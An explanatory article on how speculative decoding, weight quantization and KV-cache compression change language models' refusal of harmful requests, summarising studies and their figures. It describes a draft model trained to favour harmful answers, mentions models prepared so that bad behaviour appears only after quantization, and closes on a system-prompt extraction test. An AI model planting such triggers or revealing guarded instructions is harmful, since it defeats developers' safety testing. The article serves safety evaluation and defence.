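In speculative decoding, a second, smaller model proposes most of the text but cannot affect the output distribution. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) and *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method independently, and both prove this result. Without these proofs, speculative decoding would look riskier than batching, because the smaller model may be worse at refusing harmful requests.

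Suppose the small draft model proposes a token x. Let q(x) be the probability that the draft gives it, and p(x) the probability that the large model gives it. The server accepts the token with probability

min(1, p(x) / q(x))

Speculative decoding always keeps a drafted token x if the large model's probability for it, p(x), is at least as high as the draft model's, q(x). It sometimes rejects a token if q(x) is higher. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives a higher probability than the draft model does, with probabilities proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)).

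In an invented example, the answer to a harmful request can begin with only two tokens, "Sorry" or "Sure". The large model prefers to refuse and the draft prefers to comply:

| | "Sorry" | "Sure" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draft model's probability, q | 40% | 60% |
| Large model's probability, p | 90% | 10% |
| Draft proposes the token and the server accepts it | 40% | 10% |
| Server rejects the draft and picks this token instead | 50% | 0% |
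| Probability in the final answer | 90% | 10% |

The server accepts every "Sorry" that the draft model proposes. It accepts "Sure" with a probability of 10/60, or one in six, so "Sure" is kept in 10% of all cases. In the remaining 50%, the server rejects "Sure" and outputs "Sorry" instead, because "Sorry" is the only token to which the draft model gave too low a probability. The final probabilities, 10% for "Sure" and 90% for "Sorry", match those of the large model.

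The same holds for any number of tokens. A token x is proposed and accepted with probability q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)), which equals the smaller of p(x) and q(x). It is chosen as a replacement with probability max(0, p(x) − q(x)), because the overall chance of a rejection is the sum of those differences over all tokens. The two probabilities add up to p(x).

The draft model proposes several tokens at a time, and the server checks them in order. At the first rejection, it draws a replacement and discards the rest. If it accepts them all, it draws one more token from the large model's own probabilities, as *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) explains. A poor draft model slows generation because the server rejects more of its proposals, but it doesn't change the distribution of answers.

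Chen and colleagues claim the proof's guarantee only "within hardware numerics", that is, apart from rounding. The guarantee is also relative to the large model that does the checking, so if the provider has quantized that model or compressed its cache, speculative decoding reproduces the altered model's distribution. The proof also assumes that the code is correct, which only a test can establish.

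### A draft model trained to be harmful

In June 2026 Kadadekar published such a test on three pairs of Llama and Qwen models running in vLLM at temperature zero. At that setting, the large model's top token has a probability of one and every other token has zero, so under the strict rule the server accepts a proposed token only if the large model would have picked it itself.

Kadadekar first compared strict speculative decoding with the large model alone. Of 2,859 pairs of answers, 90.66% matched byte for byte. Kadadekar attributes the mismatches to rounding, since checking several tokens in one pass changes the shape of the computation much as batching does. Ten of the 267 altered answers, about 0.35% of all pairs, received a different safety label. The refusal rate on a standard set of 100 harmful requests did not change for any of the three pairs of models.

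Kadadekar then tried to break the guarantee. He took the draft model from one pair, a Llama model with a billion weights, and trained a copy on human preference data with the labels reversed, so that it learned to favour harmful answers. On their own, the original draft refused 93% of harmful requests and the hostile copy refused 2%. When each draft proposed text for the same large model on the same prompts, all 4,006 outputs with the hostile draft were identical to those with the original.

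This comparison is between two drafts, so it doesn't contradict the finding that 9% of answers changed when speculative decoding was switched on. The checking pass probably has the same shape whichever draft is used, which would explain why even the rounding matched. Theory predicts this result, as Kadadekar acknowledges, but the test is still useful because it rules out one kind of bug. If vLLM's code had let unchecked draft tokens through, a draft this hostile should have changed at least some of the 4,006 outputs.

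The study could reliably detect only changes in safety scores of at least 7.4 to 8.3 points, depending on the pair of models, so the scores alone don't rule out serious harm. However, the small number of changed labels makes a fall of that size unlikely. Kadadekar also tried a looser acceptance rule, and only two to four of 953 labels changed for each pair of models. A seven-point fall on the 220 harmful requests among the 953 prompts would have meant about 15 more unsafe answers.

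The paper is weakest on the switch between two 16-bit number formats, FP16 and BF16. The earlier figure of 36% to 53% for the share of output that changed comes from the abstract. In the detailed results, this is the share that stayed identical, so 47% to 64% changed. Kadadekar reports that every safety score still passed the equivalence test, which had a three-point margin, but this is doubtful for one of them. One Qwen pair's score on jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around a model's refusals) rose by 2.7 points. To pass, the upper end of the confidence interval for that rise would have to be less than 0.3 points higher, and even all 4,006 answers from that pair would be too few for such precision.

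In a larger trial, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, paired with a draft model of eight billion, refused 84% of harmful requests. Kadadekar never ran the large model without a draft model, so the figure has no baseline. The study also leaves out newer designs such as EAGLE and Medusa, which propose a tree of possible continuations.

### Looser acceptance

Strict acceptance rejects many good draft tokens, and providers can save more time by keeping some of them. *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* (2024) treats the acceptance probability and the replacement distribution as values an engineer can choose freely. The strict rule is one such choice, and others may produce an output distribution that differs from the large model's.

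*Efficient Adaptive Rejection Sampling for Accelerating Speculative Decoding in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes loosening the strict acceptance rule. Under the strict rule, the server can draw a random number U between 0 and 1 and accept the token if p(x)/q(x) is at least U. The proposed rule subtracts a tolerance from U, so acceptance is more likely. In the "Sorry" and "Sure" example, a tolerance of 0.1 raises the chance of accepting "Sure" from 16.7% to 26.7%. Since the draft model proposes "Sure" 60% of the time, the share of answers that begin with it rises from 10% to 16%. If the draft model proposed "Sure" 98% of the time, the share would reach almost 20%. The draft model's probabilities therefore affect the answer, and a hostile or badly trained draft model could do harm.

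The size of the tolerance depends on how uncertain the large model is. This makes sense for ordinary writing, where an uncertain model often has several good words to choose from. It is more worrying for harmful requests, because a small push could tip a model that is uncertain whether to refuse into complying. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) cites methods that go further, including one that accepts drafts with the right meaning even if the large model would have worded them differently. Safety then depends partly on how well the system judges meaning.

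Looser acceptance doesn't necessarily make a model less safe. In Kadadekar's experiment, the ordinary Llama draft model refused 93% of harmful requests on its own, while the large model it drafted for refused 79% of a similar set. Giving that draft model more influence might well have increased refusals. The tests at temperature zero can't show whether it would, because at that setting the looser rule Kadadekar tried gives almost the same results as the strict one.

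There is hardly any evidence on how speculative decoding affects safety at higher temperatures. Kadadekar searched for published comparisons of safety with and without speculative decoding and found only one, by Wang and colleagues. They had designed their system to change refusals by letting a safety-trained draft model influence the answer, and the effect was large. Kadadekar also notes that vendors' documentation covers the speed of speculative decoding and how many draft tokens the server accepts, but offers no evidence that it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

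## Storing the model's weights at lower precision

Quantizing the weights gives users a slightly different model from the one the developer trained, so it changes the output distribution, which strict speculative decoding provably leaves the same. The size of the difference depends on how many bits remain and how the software chooses the new values.

### Rounding a weight

The simplest four-bit method divides each weight w by a scale s and keeps the nearest whole number:

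q = round(w / s), with q between −7 and 7

To run the model, the chip computes ŵ = s × q and uses it in place of w. With a scale of 0.1, the weights 0.02, −0.06, 0.11 and 0.70 become 0, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. The first weight is now zero, the second has grown in magnitude by two thirds, and the largest is unchanged.

The largest weight has no rounding error because it sets the scale (0.70 / 7 = 0.1). Engineers call a weight much larger than its neighbours an outlier, and it makes the scale coarser for all of them. Without the 0.70, the scale could be 0.11 / 7, or about 0.016, and rounding would barely change the other three weights. Using eight bits also reduces rounding error, since q can then run from −127 to 127.

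| Original weight | 4 bits | 4 bits without the outlier | 8 bits | FP8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| −0.06 | −0.1 | −0.063 | −0.061 | −0.059 |
| 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.109 |
| 0.70 | 0.7 | (removed) | 0.700 | 0.688 |

FP8, in the last column, is an eight-bit floating-point format. The gap between its neighbouring values grows with the size of the number, so a small weight keeps its precision even next to an outlier. In the most common version, the rounding error stays below about 6% of the weight, except for numbers very close to zero.

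Software can also limit the error outliers cause by giving each small group of weights its own scale. The default four-bit format tested in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) uses groups of 64 weights, and the extra numbers stored for each group bring the total to 4.5 bits per weight. Groups of 32 are more accurate but take five bits per weight.

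### Calibration and the common formats

GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on laptops. Its sizes range from about eight bits per weight (Q8_0) down to between two and three (Q2_K). The middle sizes, such as Q4_K_M, use more bits for some sensitive parts of the model than for the rest. The basic conversion uses only the weights.

GPTQ and AWQ, the other two common four-bit methods, also use calibration data, a sample of text that the software runs through the model to see which weights matter. An error of 0.04 in a weight changes a layer's output by 0.4 if the number it multiplies is 10, but by only 0.004 if that number is 0.1. So both methods try to keep the layer's output close to the original on the sample, by making this sum small:

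Σ_x ‖Wx − Ŵx‖²

Here W is the layer's matrix of original weights, Ŵ is the rounded matrix, and x stands for each input that the sample text produces. GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts those it has not yet rounded to cancel the error so far. AWQ enlarges the important weights before rounding and shrinks the matching inputs to compensate. For example, a weight of −0.06 would round to −0.1, an error of 0.04. If AWQ doubles the weight to −0.12, it still rounds to −0.1, but halving the input makes this equivalent to −0.05, so the error falls to 0.01.

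FP8 has a different appeal. Recent data-centre chips can do arithmetic in it directly, so a provider saves computing time as well as memory. (Providers can store the KV cache in FP8 too, but that is a separate choice with its own risks.)

The sum above measures how well a layer reproduces its original output on the sample. If the sample contains no harmful requests, the software has no information about which errors would affect refusals.

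### From flipped answers to lost refusals

Early research on four-bit models was fairly reassuring. According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), Hong and colleagues found in *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024) that moderate four-bit quantization can preserve a model's trustworthiness, or even improve it, compared with coarser compression. In the same year, Dutta and colleagues showed that accuracy could stay steady even when many answers flipped. Most of their evidence came from exam-style questions, so it left open whether the flips mattered for safety.

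*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) extended the flip analysis to social bias, using 50 quantized versions of ten models. On one set of conversations, 21% of the responses changed between biased and unbiased even where the overall bias score did not change significantly. Bias worsened by up to 18.6% for some social groups and improved by up to 14.1% for others, differences that the average did not show. Four-bit versions changed four to six times as much as eight-bit ones. The results also support Dutta and colleagues' explanation that near-ties cause the flips. Uncertain answers were three to eleven times as likely to change as confident ones, and when the researchers trained a model further to make it less certain, more of its answers flipped.

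Kadadekar's June 2026 comparison of quality and refusals showed that refusals can shift heavily in one direction. It covered six models from four families, each with one to seven billion weights. The 51 combinations of model and format were six baselines, 34 compressed GGUF versions, and 11 four-bit AWQ or GPTQ versions. Kadadekar gave every version the same safety tests and the same quality tests, such as summarizing and writing code.

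In the nine versions that kept their quality but refused less, refusals fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 versions made with AWQ or GPTQ. The worst was a Llama model with a billion weights, whose refusals fell by 68 points with GPTQ and 62 with AWQ. In both cases, the main quality measure, BERTScore, which compares an answer with a reference text, rose by more than eight points. Rounding is unlikely to have made the model better, so the rise probably reflects how BERTScore works more than any improvement in the model. But teams use scores like this to decide which compressed models to release.

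| Format | Versions tested | Largest change in refusals, in points | Quality held but refusals fell | Versions Kadadekar rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GGUF, 8-bit (Q8_0) | 4 | 2.6 | 0 | 0 |
| GGUF, 6-bit (Q6_K) | 6 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| GGUF, 5-bit (Q5_K_M) | 6 | 2.7 | 0 | 0 |
| GGUF, 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 6 | 2.7 | 0 | 1 |
| GGUF, 3-bit (Q3_K_S) | 6 | 8.2 | 1 | 1 |
| GGUF, 2-bit (Q2_K) | 6 | 16.4 | 1 | 3 |
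| AWQ | 5 | 56.8 | 3 | 4 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 51.4 | 4 | 5 |

Refusals hardly changed as precision fell from eight bits to five. At four bits, the GGUF versions did far better than the AWQ and GPTQ versions, so "four-bit" alone is too vague a description for a safety claim.

The "largest change" column comes from an AI judge, Gemma 3, while the nine cases come from a separate count of refusals, and the two methods sometimes give different results. One of the nine is a three-bit version, although the judge found a change of less than ten points in every three-bit version. For a four-bit Mistral model outside the nine, the refusal rates measured by the judge and by a simple text-matching program differed by 65 points. Kadadekar therefore had a second AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 answers. It agreed with Gemma 3 on 89.9% of them, and all nine cases kept their classification. No human checked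 the labels, so errors shared by both judges could remain, but only very large errors could explain a fall of 50 or 60 points.

Kadadekar tried four measurements of the models' internals, and none could pick out the dangerous versions without asking them harmful questions. Dangerous versions did not differ reliably from the others in how uncertain they were about their first token or in how well their confidence matched their accuracy. The "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity associated with declining a request, stayed almost the same in every version, even those that had largely stopped refusing. Rounding disturbed safety-related neurons 1.39 times as much as the rest, but it did so in harmless versions too.

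A check on the wording of refusals worked better. As a model's refusals broke down, it used its stock opening phrases less often and its remaining refusals became longer and more varied. An index of these changes flagged all nine cases, along with one borderline case, and cleared 23 of the other 35 compressed versions. Kadadekar tuned the index on the same data and warns against using it elsewhere without recalibration. Calculating the index also requires the model's answers to harmful requests, and a tester who has those answers already has most of what is needed to measure refusals directly.

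*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason why output quality is a poor guide to security. Engineers tune compression to preserve task performance, but the information a model needs for its tasks is not necessarily the information that keeps it secure. According to the paper, security can improve as well as worsen, and refusals have in fact moved in both directions.

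### Why one four-bit model changes and another does not

In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) reached a much milder conclusion about AWQ than Kadadekar did. They tested nine models at 16, eight and four bits and at six temperatures, collecting about 322,000 responses. Four-bit AWQ left the success rate of attacks unchanged or lower for seven of the nine. The clearest damage was to SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest at resisting attacks, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36%. The researchers were more concerned about higher temperature, because it made some models' decisions on the same prompt very unstable even when the average barely changed. Combining quantization and temperature generally did no more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

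Kaya's experiments from November 2026 help explain how such studies can disagree. Kaya compared the four-bit versions of three models, each with three to four billion weights, with the originals on the same prompts. To test refusals, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer in some runs and had the model continue from there. In other runs, the model received a jailbreak prompt and wrote its answer from the start.

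An AI judge found that, with the forced opening, Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful answers 24.2% of the time at four bits, up from 18.0%. Kaya read a sample and estimated the rise at 19 points, with a wide interval from 6 to 33. Llama-3.2-3B showed no shift with the forced opening, but at four bits it complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. That is not a clear gain in safety, because its refusal rate on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak also rose by 5.7 points. The third model, Qwen3-4B, did not change significantly in either test.

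Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have had these effects. If W is the original weights and E is the change that rounding makes to them, the four-bit model is W + E. Kaya built other models of the form W + aE, with a equal to −1, ½ and 2, and six more in which the errors were shuffled or replaced by random noise. The effect grew roughly in proportion to a, and the estimates changed sign when the error was reversed. The average effect across the six shuffled and random-noise models was close to zero (+0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama). The pattern of rounding errors therefore mattered more than their size. The evidence is less clear for Llama, where the three shuffled models alone averaged about half the shift caused by actual rounding.

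Two four-bit versions of one model can behave differently if they were rounded differently. Kadadekar's AWQ version of Llama-3.2-3B had a refusal rate 23 percentage points lower than the original's. Kaya made an AWQ version of the same model with different software, tested it on different prompts and found no significant change. The two models that had changed under the default method showed no shift in Kaya's four-bit GGUF versions (Q4_K_M), which fits the small changes in Kadadekar's table.

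Engineers often use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a quick check after compression, but the same experiments suggest that it is an unreliable guide to changes in safety behaviour. With half the rounding error, Llama's perplexity on harmless replies rose by about 0.5%, which few engineers would notice, but its compliance with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 points. Another four-bit format, MXFP4, raised Qwen2.5-3B's perplexity by about 30% without significantly changing its results on the forced-opening test. Perplexity does detect gross failures, such as Kaya's GPTQ conversion of the same Qwen model, which was so badly broken that any quality check would have stopped it.

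### Eight bits and larger models

The ordinary-variance view is strongest at eight bits. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2025) compares formats across the Llama 3.1 family in more than 500,000 evaluations. It describes FP8 as "effectively lossless" at every model size, up to 405 billion weights.

Those results are for accuracy, but the smaller studies of refusals found much the same. Kadadekar's eight-bit versions showed small changes, and Kaya found shifts of +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points in the forced-opening test, none significant. The judge's labels still changed on 3% to 10% of the prompts, in both directions, so a provider that saw only those flips might have raised a false alarm. But with 562 prompts and that many flips, the test could reliably detect only shifts of about four points or more in the two less stable models. The test supports the claim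 that eight-bit rounding does no large harm to refusals, but a developer who promises a 99% refusal rate would need a more sensitive one.

Another gap in the evidence is how quantization affects long inputs and outputs. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) notes that earlier studies rarely used more than 2,000 tokens of input or 100 of output. Coding agents routinely exceed both figures.

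Defenders of low precision also object that the alarming four-bit results come from tiny models. Kadadekar accepts this limit and makes no claim about models with 13 billion or more weights. Within the study, the losses were smaller in larger models. With AWQ and GPTQ, refusals fell by 62 to 68 points in the one-billion-weight Llama, by 21 to 23 in the three-billion-weight Llama and by 12 to 16 in the seven-billion-weight Mistral. The seven-billion-weight Qwen was not among the nine cases with either method.

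Larger models also keep their accuracy better at four bits. Nvidia's NVFP4 is a four-bit floating-point format in which small blocks of weights share a scale. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) reports that a 253-billion-weight Nemotron model scored 75.7 on a graduate-level science test at 16 bits and 74.8 in NVFP4. DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion weights, scored 69.7 in FP8 and 69.2 in NVFP4. Small models can lose more, and how much they lose depends on the test. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that NVFP4 lowered an eight-billion-weight Llama's score by 1.3 points on a test of general knowledge and by 3.8 on school mathematics. Li and colleagues, in their study of serving reasoning models, found that a seven-billion-weight model quantized with GPTQ stayed within about 3% of the original on most tests but dropped by 15% to 25% on competition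 mathematics.

*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (Ouyang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 1,500 quantized models and found that low-bit rounding does less damage to larger models but more to those trained on more text. A frontier model is very large and trained on a lot of text, so the two effects work in opposite directions. Hua and colleagues found no consistent advantage for larger models in their bias tests, although their largest model had only 14 billion weights.

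The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who quotes the 68-point fall as a forecast for a frontier service. It doesn't show that refusals in such a service survive four-bit rounding, because the results for very large models measure mathematics and science. Small models also matter in their own right. Most chat models on phones and laptops are four-bit copies, often made by someone other than the developer, and Kaya notes that people usually check only whether the copy is still capable. (It is also possible to prepare a model so that bad behaviour appears only after quantization.)

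### What precision frontier models use

Developers of open models publish the format of their weights. DeepSeek released R1 in FP8. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models natively use the four-bit MXFP4 format. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes a family of open models from a university in Abu Dhabi, the largest of which is available in 16-bit, FP8 and NVFP4 versions. Epoch AI's cost estimate for Kimi K2.6 assumed four bits per weight.

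Nvidia has gone further and moved part of training to four bits. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a model with 12 billion weights trained this way on ten trillion tokens closely matched the accuracy of an FP8 version. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes the same approach for a newer family of models, with results comparable to 16-bit training. The incentive is considerable, because Nvidia's GB300 chips can do up to three times as many four-bit operations per second as FP8 operations.

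If a developer trains and safety-tests a model with four-bit weights, serving it in the same format introduces no new rounding error. Low precision by itself is therefore no reason to distrust the safety tests.

A company that hosts an open model can compress it again, so customers may not get the model in its published format. Evidence that large open models work well in four bits makes it plausible that closed services use similar formats, but it doesn't show which ones do, or whether a provider changed the format after its safety tests.

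### Quantizing with safety in mind

If ordinary calibration ignores refusals, one remedy is to consider safety when choosing the rounded values. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) identifies the weights that matter most for fairness and safety and protects them during quantization. Its safety tests include harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic, which is useful because Kadadekar's study included no non-English prompts.

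Companies often train an existing model further for their own purposes, which can weaken its refusals. *Q-realign* (2026) uses quantization to repair this, adjusting each layer's quantization settings so that the model's internal activity again separates harmful requests from harmless ones. This avoids another round of training, and the compressed model may end up safer than the 16-bit version it came from. However, Kadadekar found that the refusal direction stayed almost intact in models that had largely stopped refusing, so restoring an internal pattern doesn't guarantee that the refusals return.

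Developers can also prepare for compression during safety training. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) argues that even generic disturbances to a model's numbers, including rounding, can weaken its safety behaviour, and proposes safety training designed to make that behaviour withstand them. Another option is quantization-aware distillation, which trains the compressed model to imitate the original's outputs. Nvidia developed its version to recover accuracy. Whether it also recovers refusals presumably depends on whether the training text includes harmful requests.

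Each of these methods produces another set of weights. Kadadekar tested none of them but argues that engineers should check such remedies with direct safety tests, since good quality scores misled them in the first place. Kaya recommends using eight bits where memory allows. For a four-bit version, Kaya recommends comparing its refusals with the original model's on the same prompts, and running an eight-bit version alongside to show how many labels change even at eight bits.

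## Compressing the stored context

A provider that leaves a model's weights at full precision can still compress the KV cache, where the server keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens. This saves little memory in a short conversation, but each user needs a separate cache, and it grows with every token. In Epoch AI's example, the cache for a prompt of 128,000 tokens takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, so the caches of some 110 users with prompts that long would take up as much memory as the weights.

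Providers can shrink the cache by quantizing the keys and values or by evicting tokens that seem unimportant. Both happen while the model runs, without changing the weights, so safety tests of the weights, even of quantized weights, don't cover them.

### Fewer bits per key and value

In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) tested eleven open models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. They used 1,894 prompts, of which about 1,100 were requests for something harmful or private. The rest tested whether a model follows instructions and whether it refuses harmless questions. In most experiments, they simulated a compressed cache by rounding each key and value to a given number of bits before the model used it.

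Their main measure is the conditional flip rate:

conditional flip rate = (prompts refused at 16 bits but answered at b bits) / (prompts refused at 16 bits)

This rate counts only lost refusals and leaves out any that the model gains. In the study's best-known result, Mistral-7B with a four-bit cache lost 15.2% of its refusals on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, while its perplexity rose by only 3%. It answered 50 requests it had previously refused, but it also refused 44 it had previously answered, so its overall refusal rate fell only from 63.1% to 61.9%. If flips in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 50 to 44 would occur about 60% of the time. The four-bit cache clearly changed which requests Mistral refused, but there is little evidence that it made the model less likely to refuse overall.

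Other models lost most of their refusals outright. The table gives the share of AdvBench requests that nine of the models refused, in percent.

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.0 | 99.0 | 10.0 | 19.4 | 20.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 96.9 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 55.8 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 93.8 | 94.2 | 91.9 | 47.7 | 14.4 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 91.9 | 91.5 | 88.5 | 74.6 | 16.9 |
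| Mistral-7B | 63.1 | 63.3 | 61.9 | 63.5 | 17.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1 | 92.9 | 94.4 | 96.3 | 40.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 8.1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 98.1 | 98.1 | 98.5 | 97.3 | 49.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 98.8 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.1 | 1.5 |

The number of bits at which refusals break down varies widely, even among models of similar size. Gemma-2-9B's refusals break down only at two bits, while Qwen-2.5-7B's break down at six, where it lost 28% of its refusals on a set of only 19 direct harmful requests. A provider therefore can't assume that a cache format safe for one model is safe for another.

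Xu and colleagues call these failures silent, but most of them would be hard to miss. Whenever refusals on AdvBench fell by more than ten points, perplexity rose by at least a quarter, and in all but one case it at least quadrupled. Qwen-2.5-7B's perplexity went from 6.5 to 1,803 at six bits and to about 45,000 at four, which means that it predicted text no better than a guess among 45,000 equally likely tokens. Its ability to follow instructions collapsed too, from a pass rate of 69.5% to 16.8% at six bits. No competent engineer would release a model in that state. (The paper describes the rise in perplexity at six bits as 1,803-fold, but 1,803 is the perplexity itself, and the rise is about 277-fold.)

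Yi-1.5-9B is a better example of a loss that engineers might overlook. At three bits, its refusal rate fell by 17 percentage points while its perplexity rose by 26%. At four bits, perplexity rose by only 3%, yet 26 refusals became compliant answers and at most eight compliant answers became refusals, an imbalance that would rarely arise by chance. But on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the four-bit version refused slightly more often than the original. Perplexity can also rise sharply without a loss of refusals. At three bits, Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity nearly quintupled, but its refusal rate went up. This was not an improvement, because the model also refused 30% of a set of harmless questions, up from 8%.

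The test closest to ordinary practice used vLLM, which can store the cache in either of two FP8 formats. The e5m2 format uses five bits for the exponent and two for the digits. The e4m3 format uses four and three, which cuts the largest rounding error from about 11% of a number to about 6%. With Qwen-2.5-7B and 100 AdvBench prompts, e5m2 flipped 30 of the model's 99 refusals (30.3%) and e4m3 flipped seven (7.1%). In the simulation, eight-bit whole numbers flipped only 0.2%.

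The vLLM result is a serious warning because engineers tend to regard eight bits as cautious, and studies of eight-bit weights found little harm to refusals. But it comes from a single model, the most fragile of the eleven, and from few prompts, with a 95% interval for e4m3 of 3.5% to 13.9%. The result gives a provider with a different model reason to test the cache format, but it doesn't predict how that model will behave.

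### Speculative decoding over a compressed cache

Speculative decoding does not prevent this damage, because it reproduces the large model's behaviour, including the damage. Xu and colleagues used a Qwen model with half a billion weights to draft text for Qwen-2.5-7B and compressed only the larger model's cache. With that cache at four bits, refusals of AdvBench requests fell from 87.5% to zero.

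Engineers usually monitor speculative decoding by its speed and by the share of drafted tokens the server accepts. At four bits, acceptance dropped from 38.8% to 23.5% and speed from 25 to 17 tokens a second, which might have prompted someone to investigate. At three bits the model still refused nothing, but acceptance was 43.4% and speed was almost back to normal, so an engineer looking only at those two figures would think the three-bit cache was working better than the four-bit one.

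The zeros make the size of the loss look more certain than it is. Even with an uncompressed cache, the pair of models refused only 63% of the 19 direct harmful requests, while Qwen-2.5-7B alone refused 95%. Strict speculative decoding shouldn't cause such a large difference, so the code or the scoring probably differed between the two experiments.

Some quantized caches keep the newest tokens at full precision in a small buffer and compress them when it fills up. Huang and Wu (2026), in *Testing Quantized KV-Cache Maintenance*, found that draft tokens can fill this buffer and trigger the compression. If the server then rejects the draft tokens, the earlier tokens stay compressed, although they would otherwise still be exact. The practical effect may be small. In a related test that repeatedly re-encoded or reordered the cache, the model's most likely next token changed in only one of 768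 measurements, and Huang and Wu do not claim that answers generally get worse.

### Outliers and refusal directions

Xu and colleagues give a geometric explanation for why the same rounding ruins one model but not another. A key is a list of numbers, and each position in the list is a channel. Earlier research that they cite traced refusal to a few directions in a model's internal activity, meaning particular combinations of channels. Perplexity reflects all the channels together, so it may barely change when rounding damages only the few that matter for refusals.

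The damage is worst when such a channel shares its scale with an outlier, a channel with a much wider range of values. Suppose the values in an outlier channel run from 0 to 30, and those in a small channel that helps the model recognize harmful requests run from 0 to 1.5. Four bits can represent 16 values. These lie 2 apart if the whole layer uses one scale (per-tensor quantization), but only 0.1 apart in the small channel if each channel has its own scale (per-channel quantization).

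| Request | Original value in the small channel | One scale for the layer | Separate scale for the channel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Harmless | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

With the shared scale, both requests produce a zero, and this channel can no longer tell them apart.

If rounding errors are spread evenly across each step, separate scales reduce the average squared error in a channel by

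1 − (r / R)²

where r is the range of that channel and R the range of the widest one. In the example the reduction is 1 − (1.5/30)², or 99.75%. If the important channel is itself an outlier, with a range of 27, separate scales remove only 19% of the error, because the channel was already using most of the available values.

To find out which case applies to a real model, the researchers compressed one layer at a time and identified the layer where this flipped the most refusals. They then gave every channel in that layer its own scale and counted how many of the flips disappeared. All of them disappeared in Gemma-2-9B, and 54.5% did in Qwen-2.5-7B. Models also differ in how many of their layers are vulnerable. Compressing just the first of Qwen-2.5-7B's 28 layers to three bits flipped 69% of its refusals, whereas in Yi-1.5-9B, 33 of the 48 layers each flipped more than 10% when compressed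 alone. In most models, nearly all the damage came from compressing the keys rather than the values.

This explains why separate scales help some models more than others, but is less convincing about why Qwen-2.5-7B fails so early. If its refusals depend partly on outlier channels, as the researchers believe, a shared scale should represent those channels comparatively well. The paper also states that the features behind refusals are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to rounding than the rest, but the researchers inferred this figure by assuming that those features carry between a hundredth and a thousandth of the average signal strength. They chose that range because it would account for their results.

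### Repairing a quantized cache

The measurements led to repairs that need no further training. For Qwen-2.5-7B, Xu and colleagues kept the cache of the first two layers at 16 bits and the rest at four. This cut the conditional flip rate from 90.3% to 1.9% and increased the cache's memory use by 7%. For Gemma-2-9B at two bits, using a separate scale for each group of 64 channels cut the rate from 91.8% to 2.7% and increased memory use by about 3%.

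Among the eight models with a substantial problem, the repairs restored between 52% (Mistral-7B) and 98% of the lost refusals. Repairing Phi-3.5-mini took 47% more cache memory than plain quantization. Protecting more layers doesn't always help. Keeping the first four layers of Qwen-2.5-7B's cache at 16 bits worked less well than keeping two, so an engineer has to test each repair.

A better quantization method can prevent much of the damage. KIVI, an existing method that gives each channel of the keys its own scale, reduced Qwen-2.5-7B's flip rate at four bits from 90.3% to 13.8%, but the rate at two bits was still 62%. The per-channel measurement did not reliably predict how much KIVI would help. DeepSeek-7B had the second-highest score among the eight models tested with KIVI, but at two bits KIVI restored only 22% of its lost refusals.

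The whole diagnosis takes about 35 minutes of computing on one chip, a trivial expense for a commercial provider.

### Discarding parts of the prompt

Eviction removes whole tokens from the cache, and the rule for choosing them is a guess about which ones the model will use later. StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones. H2O keeps those that have received the most attention so far, and SnapKV keeps those that receive the most attention from the end of the prompt.

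In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested five such rules on a Llama model with eight billion weights and a Qwen model with 14 billion. When a prompt contained several instructions, the models began to ignore some instructions at much lower compression than others. An average score for following instructions can hide this difference.

The researchers studied the effect on system prompts, an obvious target for compression because a provider reuses them in every request. Each test prompt first told the model not to reveal its instructions (the defence), then gave a directive about how to answer. The researchers compressed only the system prompt, asked the model to reveal its instructions, and measured how much of the directive's wording appeared in the reply.

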